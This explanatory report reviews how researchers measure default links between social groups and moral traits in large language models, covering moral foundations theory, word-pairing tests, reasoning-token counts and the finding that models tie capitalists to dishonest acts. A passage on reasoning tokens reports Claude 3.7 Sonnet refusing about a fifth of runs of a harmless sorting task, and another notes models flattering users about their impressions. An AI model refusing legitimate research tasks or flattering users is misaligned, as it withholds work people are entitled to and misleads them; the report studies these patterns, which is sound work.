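# Default associations between social groups and moral traits in large language models, and whether they persist across model versions

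## What does it mean for a model to link a group with a moral trait by default?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in reply to other text. They learn from huge quantities of human writing and reproduce patterns in it, including patterns in which kinds of people are described as honest, loyal or kind. A model has a default association when its output links a social group to a trait even though the prompt neither states the link nor asks the model to play a role.

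*Detecting Subtle Biases* (Bali, Farsi and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models about a thousand one-line descriptions of behaviour, such as "A person frequently lies and deceives others", and asked them to rate how likely the person was to be a socialist, a capitalist or a communist. Nothing in that description bears on politics. Yet across all the unethical acts in the set, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, assigned an average of 57% of the likelihood to the capitalist, 22% to the socialist and 21% to the communist. For neutral acts such as eating lunch, it assigned about a third to each.

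### Prompts, training and defaults

A prompt is the text that a model receives, such as a question, a document, or a set of instructions. Developers train a model to respond to prompts in two stages. In pretraining, they use an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Links between groups and traits can form at this stage simply because writers often put certain words near each other. In post-training, developers train the model further, often on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. This stage can weaken or change existing links, or add new ones.

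A model's answer always depends on a prompt, so "default" needs a definition. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) define a default response as the one a model gives when the prompt contains only the task instructions. They asked each question 50 times and took the majority answer, so their default is a tendency over many runs. They compared it with the answers to persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as "You are politically liberal." They also assumed that the default reflects what the model would answer in any application. That is a large assumption, since real users surround their questions with all sorts of other text.

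The GPT-5 case meets this convention only roughly. Bali and colleagues' prompt opens by telling the model that it is an expert who can predict a person's ideology from behaviour. This mild role encourages the model to find a connection where "no idea" might be the better reply. But the prompt doesn't hint that the liar should be a capitalist, so the direction of the association came from the model, though the wording may have contributed to its size.

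### Moral conduct and moral priorities

"Moral trait" can refer to moral conduct or moral priorities, which are easy to confuse. Moral conduct is how ethically people expect a group's members to behave, as in the expectation that capitalists lie. Moral priorities are the values that people think a group weighs most, as in the expectation that conservatives care more than liberals about respect for authority. A difference in priorities does not make one group more ethical than another, since someone who puts loyalty above fairness may still return a lost wallet.

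Research on moral priorities mostly uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds. Graham, Haidt and Nosek tested the theory on the political left and right, in the United States and elsewhere, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009). The examples below come from their questionnaires.

| Foundation | Example from the 2009 studies | Who rated the concern as more relevant |
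|---|---|---|
| Care | Kicking a dog in the head for money | Liberals |
| Fairness | Whether someone was denied their rights | Liberals |
| Loyalty | Renouncing one's citizenship for money | Conservatives |
| Authority | A soldier obeying orders he disagrees with | Conservatives |
| Purity | Accepting a blood transfusion from a child molester for money | Conservatives |

Their first study had 1,613 adult volunteers from a research website: 902 liberals, 366 moderates, 264 conservatives and 81 who gave no political identity. Participants rated how relevant 15 considerations, three for each foundation, were when they decided whether something was right or wrong, from 0 (never relevant) to 5 (always relevant). Liberals rated care and fairness much higher than the other three foundations, while conservatives spread their ratings more evenly. The pattern held in the United States, in Britain and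 in a mixed group of other countries, and it remained after adjusting for age, gender, education and income.

The pattern was also fairly modest. The standardised effect of political identity averaged about 0.25 across the five foundations, so liberals and conservatives overlapped a great deal. People across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals did not dismiss loyalty, authority or purity. The sharpest contrasts were between people at the two extremes.

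Three further studies used other methods. In one, 2,212 Americans judged concrete statements, with much the same result. In another, thousands of volunteers said how much money they would need to break various taboos, and conservatives asked for more than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity. The expected liberal lead on care and fairness disappeared, and even reversed slightly, once the researchers adjusted for religious attendance and other factors. The last study counted moral words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons. Loyalty words such as "group" and "nation" were more common in the liberal Unitarian sermons, but raters who read them in context found that liberal preachers often used them to argue against group loyalty. Inferring a model's associations from its vocabulary alone could lead to the same kind of mistake.

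Graham and colleagues acknowledged that their averages do not describe any national population, because the volunteers had found the websites themselves, although an early nationally representative survey had shown the same pattern. They also acknowledged that the three authority items in the first study had low internal consistency.

A more basic challenge came from *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2025), in which British and American respondents compared pairs of concrete moral violations. People on the left and right showed broadly similar intuitions on this task. Both findings can be right, because people on the left and right differ in the principles they endorse but differ much less when they rank actual violations. This makes the human baseline for evaluating language models somewhat uncertain.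 A model that describes conservatives as caring more about authority is right about what they endorse, but may still overstate how differently they judge specific acts.

### Warmth and competence

Moral foundations theory describes what people value and does not predict who behaves well, so it does little to explain the stereotype of the lying capitalist. The stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, is more useful for conduct. It places groups on two scales, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly or hostile a group's intentions seem, and competence is how able the group seems to act on them.

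Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, turned the theory into a method for analysing text. Their word lists divide warmth into sociability ("friendly", "pleasant") and morality ("trustworthy", "sincere", "honest" versus "dishonest", "selfish", "unfair"), and competence into ability and agency. Linking a group with dishonesty therefore places it low on warmth. The researchers tested the method on 24 groups, using stereotype words that crowdworkers had written for each, and it placed about two-thirds of the groups in the quadrant expected from earlier psychological surveys.

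Many stereotypes are mixed. In the surveys behind the theory, people tend to see the elderly as warm but not very capable, and rich people and businesspeople as capable but cold. GPT-5 portrays capitalists much like the second type, as able people with suspect intentions. The association may come from this stereotype, which would explain how a model could link capitalists with dishonesty without portraying them negatively in general. That is only a guess, and Bali and colleagues did not test it.

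Moral priorities have no natural place on the warmth scale. Respect for authority can look warm to one observer and cold to another.

### Belief, own lean and treatment

"Political bias" in a model can mean at least three things. On the authority foundation, for example, a model has a belief about a group if its output describes conservatives as especially respectful of authority. "Belief" here is shorthand for a regular pattern in what a model produces and implies nothing about a mind. If the model itself rates disobedience as a minor matter, that is part of its own lean, meaning the political side its answers resemble. Giving a worse answer to a user who mentions being conservative is an example of treatment.

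*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives the clearest illustration of own lean. Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios, most of which violate a single moral foundation, and had each model rate how wrong the act was from 0 to 4. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The scenarios use a version of moral foundations theory that adds a sixth foundation, liberty. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenarios for a 2015 study.

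The models ranked the scenarios in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. By the 2009 results, this is a liberal profile. Kirgis also found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average than smaller and earlier ones, in the same liberal direction. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human average.

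The comparison relies on only one human sample, which was already ten years old, and the trend with capability comes from a plot that reduces each model's ratings to two dimensions. Kirgis could not determine whether pretraining or post-training causes the gap. He suggests that loyalty may score low because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. His newest models date from the first half of 2025, so we can't tell from his data whether the trend continued. If it did, the models in use in December 2026 would be even further from the human ratings.

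Models' own leanings have not always pointed this way. When Abdulhai and colleagues gave a moral foundations questionnaire to PaLM and several versions of GPT-3, most of the default profiles were closest to those of conservative respondents. The exception was a version that OpenAI was thought to have trained on human feedback, whose profile was closest to that of Korean moderates. Both the models and the test had changed by 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from each.

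None of this establishes what a model believes about conservatives, because a model with a liberal profile could still describe them accurately, as a liberal political scientist can. A model's beliefs about a group also don't determine how it treats people in that group, and there is some direct evidence that measures of belief and treatment can give different results. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small open models (Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B) write messages in the voice of users with a given trait, such as friendliness or laziness. They then fed each message back and had the model rate the user's warmth and competence. When asked "What is your impression of me?", the models mostly gave flattering answers, which matched the intended trait about as often as random guesses would. Versions without instruction training did not always flatter the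 user, so post-training may be responsible.

Using simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, Deas and McKeown could recover the intended trait far more reliably than from the models' flattering answers. These internal impressions also predicted the quality of the model's reply and how much it hedged. A model's description of a person can thus be a poor guide to how it will respond to them. The same gap can exist for groups, which is why researchers distinguish explicit associations, which appear in a model's answers to direct questions, from implicit ones, which appear only in indirect tasks such as pairing words or writing stories.

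Results from indirect tasks also need careful interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) measures altruism in 24 models with separate tests of word association, self-report and behaviour. It warns that the word association test captures links in meaning and should not be treated as a measure of unconscious attitudes.

### Stereotypes and accurate generalisations

Some beliefs about groups are true on average. For example, psychologists have measured that American conservatives give more weight to authority than liberals do. A model that associates conservatives with authority is making an accurate generalisation if its output gets the direction and rough size of the difference right and presents it as an average. The association is a stereotype if the difference is false or exaggerated, or if the model applies it to an individual regardless of what else is known about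 that person. Stereotypes can also be flattering. Fraser and colleagues give the example "all women are nurturing", which sounds kind but still prescribes a role that many women may not want.

Researchers need data on a group to check whether a belief about it is accurate, and such data exist for moral priorities. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) compared the moral concerns that American liberals and conservatives hold with those each side attributes to the other, and the same comparison can be made with the concerns a model attributes to them. Beliefs about conduct are harder to check. Bali and colleagues collected no evidence on how honestly socialists or capitalists behave, and they treat any moral gap between the groups as an undesirable stereotype, which is defensible for a label as loose as "capitalist". Their results therefore show that the models draw a moral distinction, but not whether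 it has any basis.

Accuracy and fairness are also separate questions, though people readily merge them. In a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, participants learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. About 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors, and participants rated Person X poorly on accuracy and intelligence as well as on fairness and justness. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats the scenario with GPT-4o and a Claude model. Both rated Person X poorly on all four traits, and Claude mostly gave the lowest possible rating.

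Person X's statement is accurate, but only by a small margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of men and 1% of women are doctors, and that doctors are 100,000 times as likely as other people to have performed surgery. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives a 99.95% chance that the man is a doctor and a 99.90% chance that the woman is. Many people would still find the statement unfair to make.

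Data on groups cannot settle that second complaint. To test for unfair treatment, a researcher has to change only the group label in a person's description and see whether the model's response changes. A model could report the measured gap between liberals and conservatives exactly and still fail this test, for instance by assuming that a particular conservative user wants to hear that the boss is always right.

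## How can such a link be measured?

The same model can look unbiased on one test and heavily biased on another. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 a standard benchmark that tests whether a model guesses answers from a person's race, gender or other social group. On questions with too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly indicated this 98% of the time. But when asked to write "black" or "white" beside each of sixteen words, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

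Researchers use six main methods to look for default associations.

| Method | What the model has to do | What researchers count | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Rate a group, or agree or disagree with a statement about it | The rating | Links that post-training has taught the model not to state |
| Assigning acts | Say which of several groups a person probably belongs to, given something the person did | Each group's share of good and bad acts | Whether the model would make the link if nobody asked it to choose |
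| Word pairing | Write one of two group words beside each word in a list | Pairs that match a stereotype | Whether the link concerns people or another meaning of the word |
| Stories and profiles | Write about a person from a group | Traits that appear more often for one group | Links that a uniformly cheerful tone hides |
| Reasoning tokens | Sort names by a rule that fits or breaks a stereotype | The length of the model's working | Why the working was longer |
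| Internal activations | Process some text | Patterns in the model's internal numbers | Whether the pattern affects the answer |

### Direct ratings and assigned acts

Direct ratings measure explicit associations. They are easy to collect, and researchers can put the same question to people and compare the answers. Their main weakness is that post-training targets this kind of question. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly. But most of the word-pairing results showed bias, with the models tending to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in both English and Spanish.

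Bali and colleagues used a less direct method, assigning acts, to study socialists, capitalists and communists. The question is about a person who lies, and the researcher infers the link to the group from the answer. The groups' shares add up to 100%, so the result is always relative. A model that expected all three groups to lie constantly would produce the same even split as one that expected none of them to lie. The tendency score, which subtracts a group's share of unethical acts from its share of ethical ones, has the same limitation.

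### Word pairing

Bai and colleagues adapted their word test from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. A participant sorts words or faces as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, White faces and pleasant words share a key, and Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In the second round, the pairings switch. If the participant is slower in that round, psychologists infer that the first set of pairings comes to mind more easily.

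Researchers disagree about what this delay means. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used implicit bias test* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of over 100,000 test sessions, which suggests that scores depend more on conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) sets out another view, that the test measures which words and groups a person has often encountered together, whatever that person believes. This second view suits language models well because they learn from patterns in which words appear together.

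A chatbot has no keys to press, so Bai and colleagues dropped the timing and kept the pairing. Their prompt contains a shuffled list of words, half from each of two categories, and tells the model to write one of two group words beside each. Call the group words *a* and *b*, and the categories that stereotypes link with them *A* and *B*. If N(a, A) is the number of words from category *A* that the model pairs with *a*, the score is:

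bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

The score runs from −1 (every pair contradicts the stereotype) to 1 (every pair matches it), and an even mixture gives 0. In one run, GPT-4 had to pair seven humanities subjects and seven sciences with "girl" or "boy". It wrote "girl" beside five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" beside five sciences and two humanities. This run scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. The black and white list at the start of this section scores 1.

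The formula divides by the number of words assigned to each group word, but the worked example in the same paper divides by the length of each category's list, as Apsel and Jones also do. The two versions agree when the model uses both group words equally often, but can differ when it doesn't. For example, if "Julia" gets three of seven wedding words and "Ben" gets six of seven office words, the score is 0.29 by list length and 0.35 by the printed formula. Scores from different studies may therefore not be exactly comparable.

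The main evaluation, run between March and May 2024, covered eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca-7B. It tested 21 stereotypes about race (nine), gender (four), religion (three) and health, including age and disability (five). None concerned politics. On average, the models paired words stereotypically for all but two of the 21, those involving Asian and Hispanic names. Bias was strongest for race, and larger models tended to show more of it than smaller ones. GPT-4's stereotypical pairings were unexpected because it had also done well on two other benchmarks, one that compares the tone of texts about different groups and one made up of yes-or-no decisions.

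Some of the racial result may come from other uses of the word "black". A model could have learned part of the negative link from phrases such as "black mood", "black market" and "black magic". The words "black" and "white" gave the highest scores, while names of African origin gave lower ones. Political labels have the same problem, since "liberal" can mean generous and "conservative" can mean cautious. The format may also inflate scores, because a model writes the whole list in one response and may continue the pattern of its first few pairs.

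Bai and colleagues then tested whether the pairings were related to decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. The eight models disadvantaged the marginalised group more than half the time for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in word pairing. For GPT-4, each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This correlation comes from prompts that contained both tasks, and the decisions closely matched the word lists, so the first answer may have influenced the second. GPT-4 was also less biased when it had to say yes or no about one person than when it had to choose between two.

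The scores also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones ran the word test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes and 50 runs of each. The average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when they switched its reasoning on. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Developers increasingly leave reasoning on by default, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in December 2026.

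Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that often appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. It therefore seems to weaken socially sensitive associations specifically, perhaps because post-training has taught some models to recognize them. If so, a low score on a well-known stereotype, such as race and guilt, is weak evidence of a low score on a less familiar one, such as capitalists and lying.

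### Stories and open-ended discovery

A word-pairing test can only find associations that a researcher has already thought of. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026) starts instead from stories written by three fairly small open models (Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3.2 11B and Qwen3-8B). Each story had up to ten sentences and one or two characters. The characters varied in gender, race or religion, and the stories were set in 87 everyday locations. The two-character version alone produced over 29,000 stories for each model and style of prompt.

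The framework then works in three stages:

1. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, lists each character's defining traits and splits compound ones, so that "conversational and laid-back" becomes two traits. A separate program merges traits that mean nearly the same thing.
2. Each trait receives a distinctiveness score for each group and type of location. The score is (n − m) / N, where n is the number of the group's trait lists that contain the trait, m is the number for whichever other group has it least often, and N is the group's total. The framework keeps a trait if the score is above zero and a chi-squared test, which checks whether a difference could easily be chance, gives a probability below 5%.
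3. Qwen3-32B removes traits that are true by definition, such as "female" for women.

In a hand check of 50 stories, the first stage found almost 99% of the traits the researchers had identified, and 93% of the traits it listed were correct.

Some of the results match familiar stereotypes, such as Asian characters who struggle to communicate. Others do not, such as Black characters who are successful entrepreneurs, and a researcher working from a fixed list would probably not have looked for them.

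The distinctiveness score can overstate how distinctive a trait is, because it compares a group only with the lowest-scoring alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "anxious" appears in 30 of 100 stories about White characters, 29 about Asian characters, 28 about Black characters and 5 about Middle Eastern characters. The first three groups score 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, so the trait counts as distinctive for all three, even though the main difference is that it is rare for Middle Eastern characters. This may have happened in practice, since "anxious" appears for both White and Asian characters among the strongest racial associations in legal settings. The 5% threshold is also lenient when a study tests a very large number of traits, because about one in twenty unrelated traits would pass by chance.

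The number of associations also depends on the tone of the prompt. When the prompt didn't set a tone, Llama-3.2 3B wrote mostly friendly stories, from which the framework extracted 277 associations for women and 167 for men. When the prompt called for difficulties and conflict, the totals rose to 524 and 329. It's debatable whether the extra associations are defaults, since the prompt required something negative, although it didn't specify which character should be frustrated or anxious. Pan and colleagues did not study political groups, but their method would be easy to apply to them, for example by having a model write about a socialist and a capitalist at work and checking which of them it portrays as honest.

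### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens (words and word fragments) in those steps. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) uses this count as a counterpart to human reaction time.

Their prompt lists the words for two groups and two attributes, then states a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", or the reverse. Finally, it gives a single name, such as Steve, for the model to sort. The researchers look for bias by comparing how many tokens the model uses under each rule, since it can answer correctly just by following the rule. They ran ten such tests, each with twenty wordings, on five models, totaling 12,920 runs per model.

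The table gives the average number of tokens for three of the tests. In each cell, the first number is for the rule that fits the usual association and the second for the rule that breaks it.

| Model | Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | Men and women, career and family | White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 64 / 126 | 70 / 99 | 330 / 522 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 196 / 259 | 177 / 209 | 222 / 230 |
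| gpt-oss-20b | 106 / 194 | 94 / 108 | 140 / 149 |
| Qwen3-8B | 238 / 441 | 175 / 181 | 295 / 317 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 232 / 253 | 280 / 213 | 386 / 339 |

Four of the models used more tokens in most of the tests when they had to go against the association. The effect was largest overall for o3-mini, which used 53% more on average, although its counts are approximate because OpenAI reports them only in multiples of 64. For DeepSeek-R1, the racial differences were small, and the difference on one of the three sets of names could have been due to chance.

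Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the usual pattern for flowers and insects, for musical instruments and weapons, and for young and old people. On race and gender, it instead used more tokens for the rule that fits the stereotype. It refused to answer in 21% of runs, almost always on race, and 84% of those refusals came under the rule that fits the stereotype. By contrast, 85% of o3-mini's refusals came under the rule that breaks it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main comparison.

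The researchers suspect that Claude's safety training caused the reversal. Claude's reasoning discussed the task's relevance to bias far more often than the other models' did, and it frequently mentioned the Implicit Association Test. But it mentioned the test more often under the stereotype-breaking rule, where it used fewer tokens, so recognising the test doesn't explain the reversal by itself. The reversal also doesn't mean that Claude links women with careers. Claude may have used some of the extra tokens to decide whether to comply with a rule that looked offensive, in which case the token count reflects caution as well as difficulty.

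It isn't obvious that extra tokens indicate bias. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes them as effort and compares the result to people taking longer to process information that defies a stereotype. But a task can take effort because it is unfamiliar. Relative to run-to-run variation in token counts, every model's largest gap in the expected direction came from flowers and insects or from instruments and weapons, where finding one less pleasant than the other isn't prejudice. Token counts also vary with difficulty. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models generally use more tokens on harder arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which covers three of Lee and Lai's five models, token use rose as puzzles became harder, then fell once they became too hard.

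The comparison with human reaction times is also questionable. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared token counts with people's reaction times to invented words and found no general match.

The extra tokens probably reflect a conflict between the rule and what the model has learned to expect. That is enough to establish an association, but it doesn't show that the model judges a group harshly or that its answers would change. A third rule, such as pairing men with rivers and women with mountains, could help separate the effect of the stereotype from that of unfamiliarity, because the pairing would be unfamiliar without contradicting any stereotype. If breaking the stereotype still took more tokens than following this arbitrary rule, unfamiliarity alone could not explain the gap.

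### Reading internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of relying on its answers. A common approach is to give the model sentences about a concept, along with comparison sentences, and find the direction in the space of activations that best separates the two sets. Researchers can then check where text about a group falls along that direction.

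*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds such directions for the five moral foundations in 14 models, using text about ordinary social norms for comparison. In all 14, the directions for loyalty and authority were almost the same. If a model's activations linked conservatives with authority, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the link was really with loyalty. In 12 of the models, the direction for fairness was closer to authority than to care, whereas the classic account based on human questionnaires groups fairness with care.

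An older technique uses embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words have similar lists. Bai and colleagues compared embedding scores with GPT-4's word pairings and found a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts, rising to 0.72 when they averaged over the prompts for each stereotype. They used embeddings from separate OpenAI models because they could not access GPT-4's own. The embeddings predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than its word pairings did.

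Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of most leading commercial models, which seriously limits the use of methods that depend on them. Even when researchers have access, a pattern they find in the activations is not necessarily one that the model uses. Deas and McKeown's study of user impressions is stronger evidence than most on this point, because they also checked that the internal patterns predicted the quality of the model's replies.

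### Choosing a baseline

To call a result biased, researchers need a baseline, which is the result they would expect from an unbiased model. Bai and colleagues use equal shares, meaning a score of 0 in word pairing and an even split in decisions. Bali and colleagues also look at how the model assigns morally neutral acts. A third option is to use survey data on what the groups are actually like.

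The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to assign dishonest acts to socialists, capitalists or communists, and gives 40% of them to capitalists. Equal shares would be 33%, so the model seems biased against capitalists. Now suppose it also gives capitalists 50% of neutral acts such as eating lunch, perhaps reflecting an assumption that most people live under capitalism. Compared with that baseline, 40% is lower than expected, so the model seems biased in their favor.

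The neutral baseline is better because it removes the effect of the model's estimate of how common each group is. The choice of baseline makes little difference for GPT-5, which assigned about a third of the neutral acts to each group. But the acts must also be neutral between the groups. Including "reading a financial newspaper", for example, would raise the capitalists' share for reasons unrelated to morality or to how common capitalists are.

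Survey data can also change the conclusion about moral priorities. Suppose a model rates the importance of authority 0.6 points higher for conservatives than for liberals on a five-point scale. Under an equal-shares baseline, any gap counts as bias. Compared with survey data, the model would understate the difference if the real gap were 0.9 and double it if the real gap were 0.3. The exaggeration factor (gamma) builds on this kind of comparison, so it depends on the survey used. Blumenau and Lauderdale's disagreement with Graham and colleagues shows that different questions can produce different human gaps.

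### Do questionnaires and rating scales work on models?

Many studies give models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. These questionnaires need to be reliable (they give consistent results when nothing important has changed) and valid (they measure what they claim to measure). *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) checked the reliability and validity of standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations in 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral.

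When the researchers rephrased the questions, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 Americans. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, many models changed their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. Models like these seem to respond partly to an option's position or number.

Validity was worse. For each questionnaire, Jung and colleagues picked a realistic task in which the same attitude might show. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and White users, and advise people on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires were valid, models with higher scores would show more of the attitude in the task, but the correlations were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women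 that emphasised their warmth and generosity, an emphasis linked to worse outcomes in research on hiring.

This result is limited because there was only one task per questionnaire and a dictionary of gendered words is a crude measure of sexism. But it fits with later work. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses questions written specially for models and still finds a gap between their self-reports and their behavior, so better wording alone may not fix the problem. These questionnaires mostly measure a model's own leanings, but direct ratings of a group use the same answer formats and can have the same problem.

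People also tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which raises agreement by roughly 10%. Survey designers counter this by including opposing statements. Someone who agrees both that conservatives are honest and that they are dishonest is probably agreeing regardless of what the statements say. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) applies this check to newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by averaging their answers to both kinds of statement.

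Models do not necessarily share the human tendency to answer "yes". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, questions about legal texts, wording the questions in several ways. In English, the models leaned towards "no". Changing a neutral choice between two options into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. For four of the five models, "no" also became more common when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and it's uncertain whether the effect extends beyond legal texts. If it does, a model could answer "no" to both "Are capitalists dishonest?" and "Are capitalists honest?", and whether it looked prejudiced would depend on which question was asked.

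Numerical scales can cause similar problems. In *Assessing GPT's Bias Towards Stigmatized Social Groups*, Kashif and Patel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how willing they would be to live near, work with or otherwise deal with an American or North Korean with a mental illness. They used two scales. On the first, 0 meant "definitely willing" and 3 meant "definitely unwilling", and the second reversed the numbers. The table converts both sets of averages so that a higher number always means more willing.

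| Model | American, first scale | American, flipped scale | North Korean, first scale | North Korean, flipped scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.20 | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.37 | 2.43 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 2.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4o, the gap between Americans and North Koreans was 0.17 points on the first scale and 1.80 on the second. Almost all of the change came from the ratings for Americans. The model seemed unwilling towards them on one scale and very willing on the other, possibly because it tended to give Americans high numbers whichever way the scale ran. The study was small, and Kashif and Patel say they need more trials. But North Koreans fared worse on both scales in all three models, so the results give some evidence of the direction of the bias, though very little of its size.

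## Which groups do models expect to behave well or badly?

The broadest evidence on moral conduct comes from Bali and colleagues, who tested twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on five ways of grouping people. Every model linked worse behaviour to capitalists than to socialists, to people with little schooling than to people with doctorates, and to overweight people than to athletic people. Eight models also linked worse behaviour to immigrants than to citizens, while the other four treated the two groups alike.

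The study includes no models from Anthropic or Chinese developers, and its newest model is GPT-5. The models in use in December 2026 are newer, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

### How an act becomes a score

The dataset has 1,016 short scenarios, of which 150 are neutral. The researchers wrote the ethical scenarios by hand, based on virtues such as honesty, patience and generosity, and had GPT-4o write an unethical version of each. In one pair, a person at a pharmacy sees an elderly customer who is short of money for medicine. The person pays part of the cost in the ethical version, and laughs and walks away in the unethical one. Annotators checked the unethical and neutral scenarios. All twelve models correctly classified every scenario as ethical, unethical or neutral, so the results are unlikely to be due to models misreading the scenarios.

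For each scenario, the model writes an explanation for every group and then rates how likely the person is to belong to it, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers convert the ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and divide each by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. They ran every scenario five times, shuffling the order of the groups. A group's tendency score is then an average over all N pairs of scenarios:

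tendency score = (1/N) × Σ (share of the ethical act − share of its unethical counterpart)

Here is one pair with invented ratings.

| | Socialist | Capitalist | Communist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for the ethical act | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the ethical act | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rating for the unethical act | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Share of the unethical act | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Difference | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

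The differences add up to zero because the shares add up to 1. If one group's score falls, at least one other group's must rise, so a bad score for capitalists and a good one for socialists are partly the same finding. Citizens and immigrants are the only two groups in their set, so their two scores are a single finding.

The five-point scale keeps scores well inside the −1 to +1 range that Bali and colleagues describe. With three groups, the largest possible share of an ethical act is 5/(5 + 1 + 1), or 0.71, and the smallest possible share of an unethical act is 1/(1 + 5 + 5), or 0.09, so no group can score above 0.62 or below −0.62. The limit is 0.67 with two groups and 0.56 with four, so a score that looks moderate can be close to the maximum.

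### Capitalists, socialists and communists

Across the twelve models, capitalists scored between −0.41 and −0.19, and socialists between +0.14 and +0.35. The lowest score for capitalists, from Llama 3.1 405B, is about two-thirds of the way to the limit. GPT-5's scores were the closest to zero for both groups.

Communists scored between −0.04 and +0.14, but these near-zero scores don't simply mean that the models are indifferent. The table gives the shares behind the scores for two of the models.

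| Model | Group | Ethical acts | Unethical acts | Neutral acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Socialist | 37% | 22% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Capitalist | 38% | 57% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | Communist | 25% | 21% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Socialist | 50% | 24% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Capitalist | 24% | 65% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Communist | 26% | 12% | 16% |

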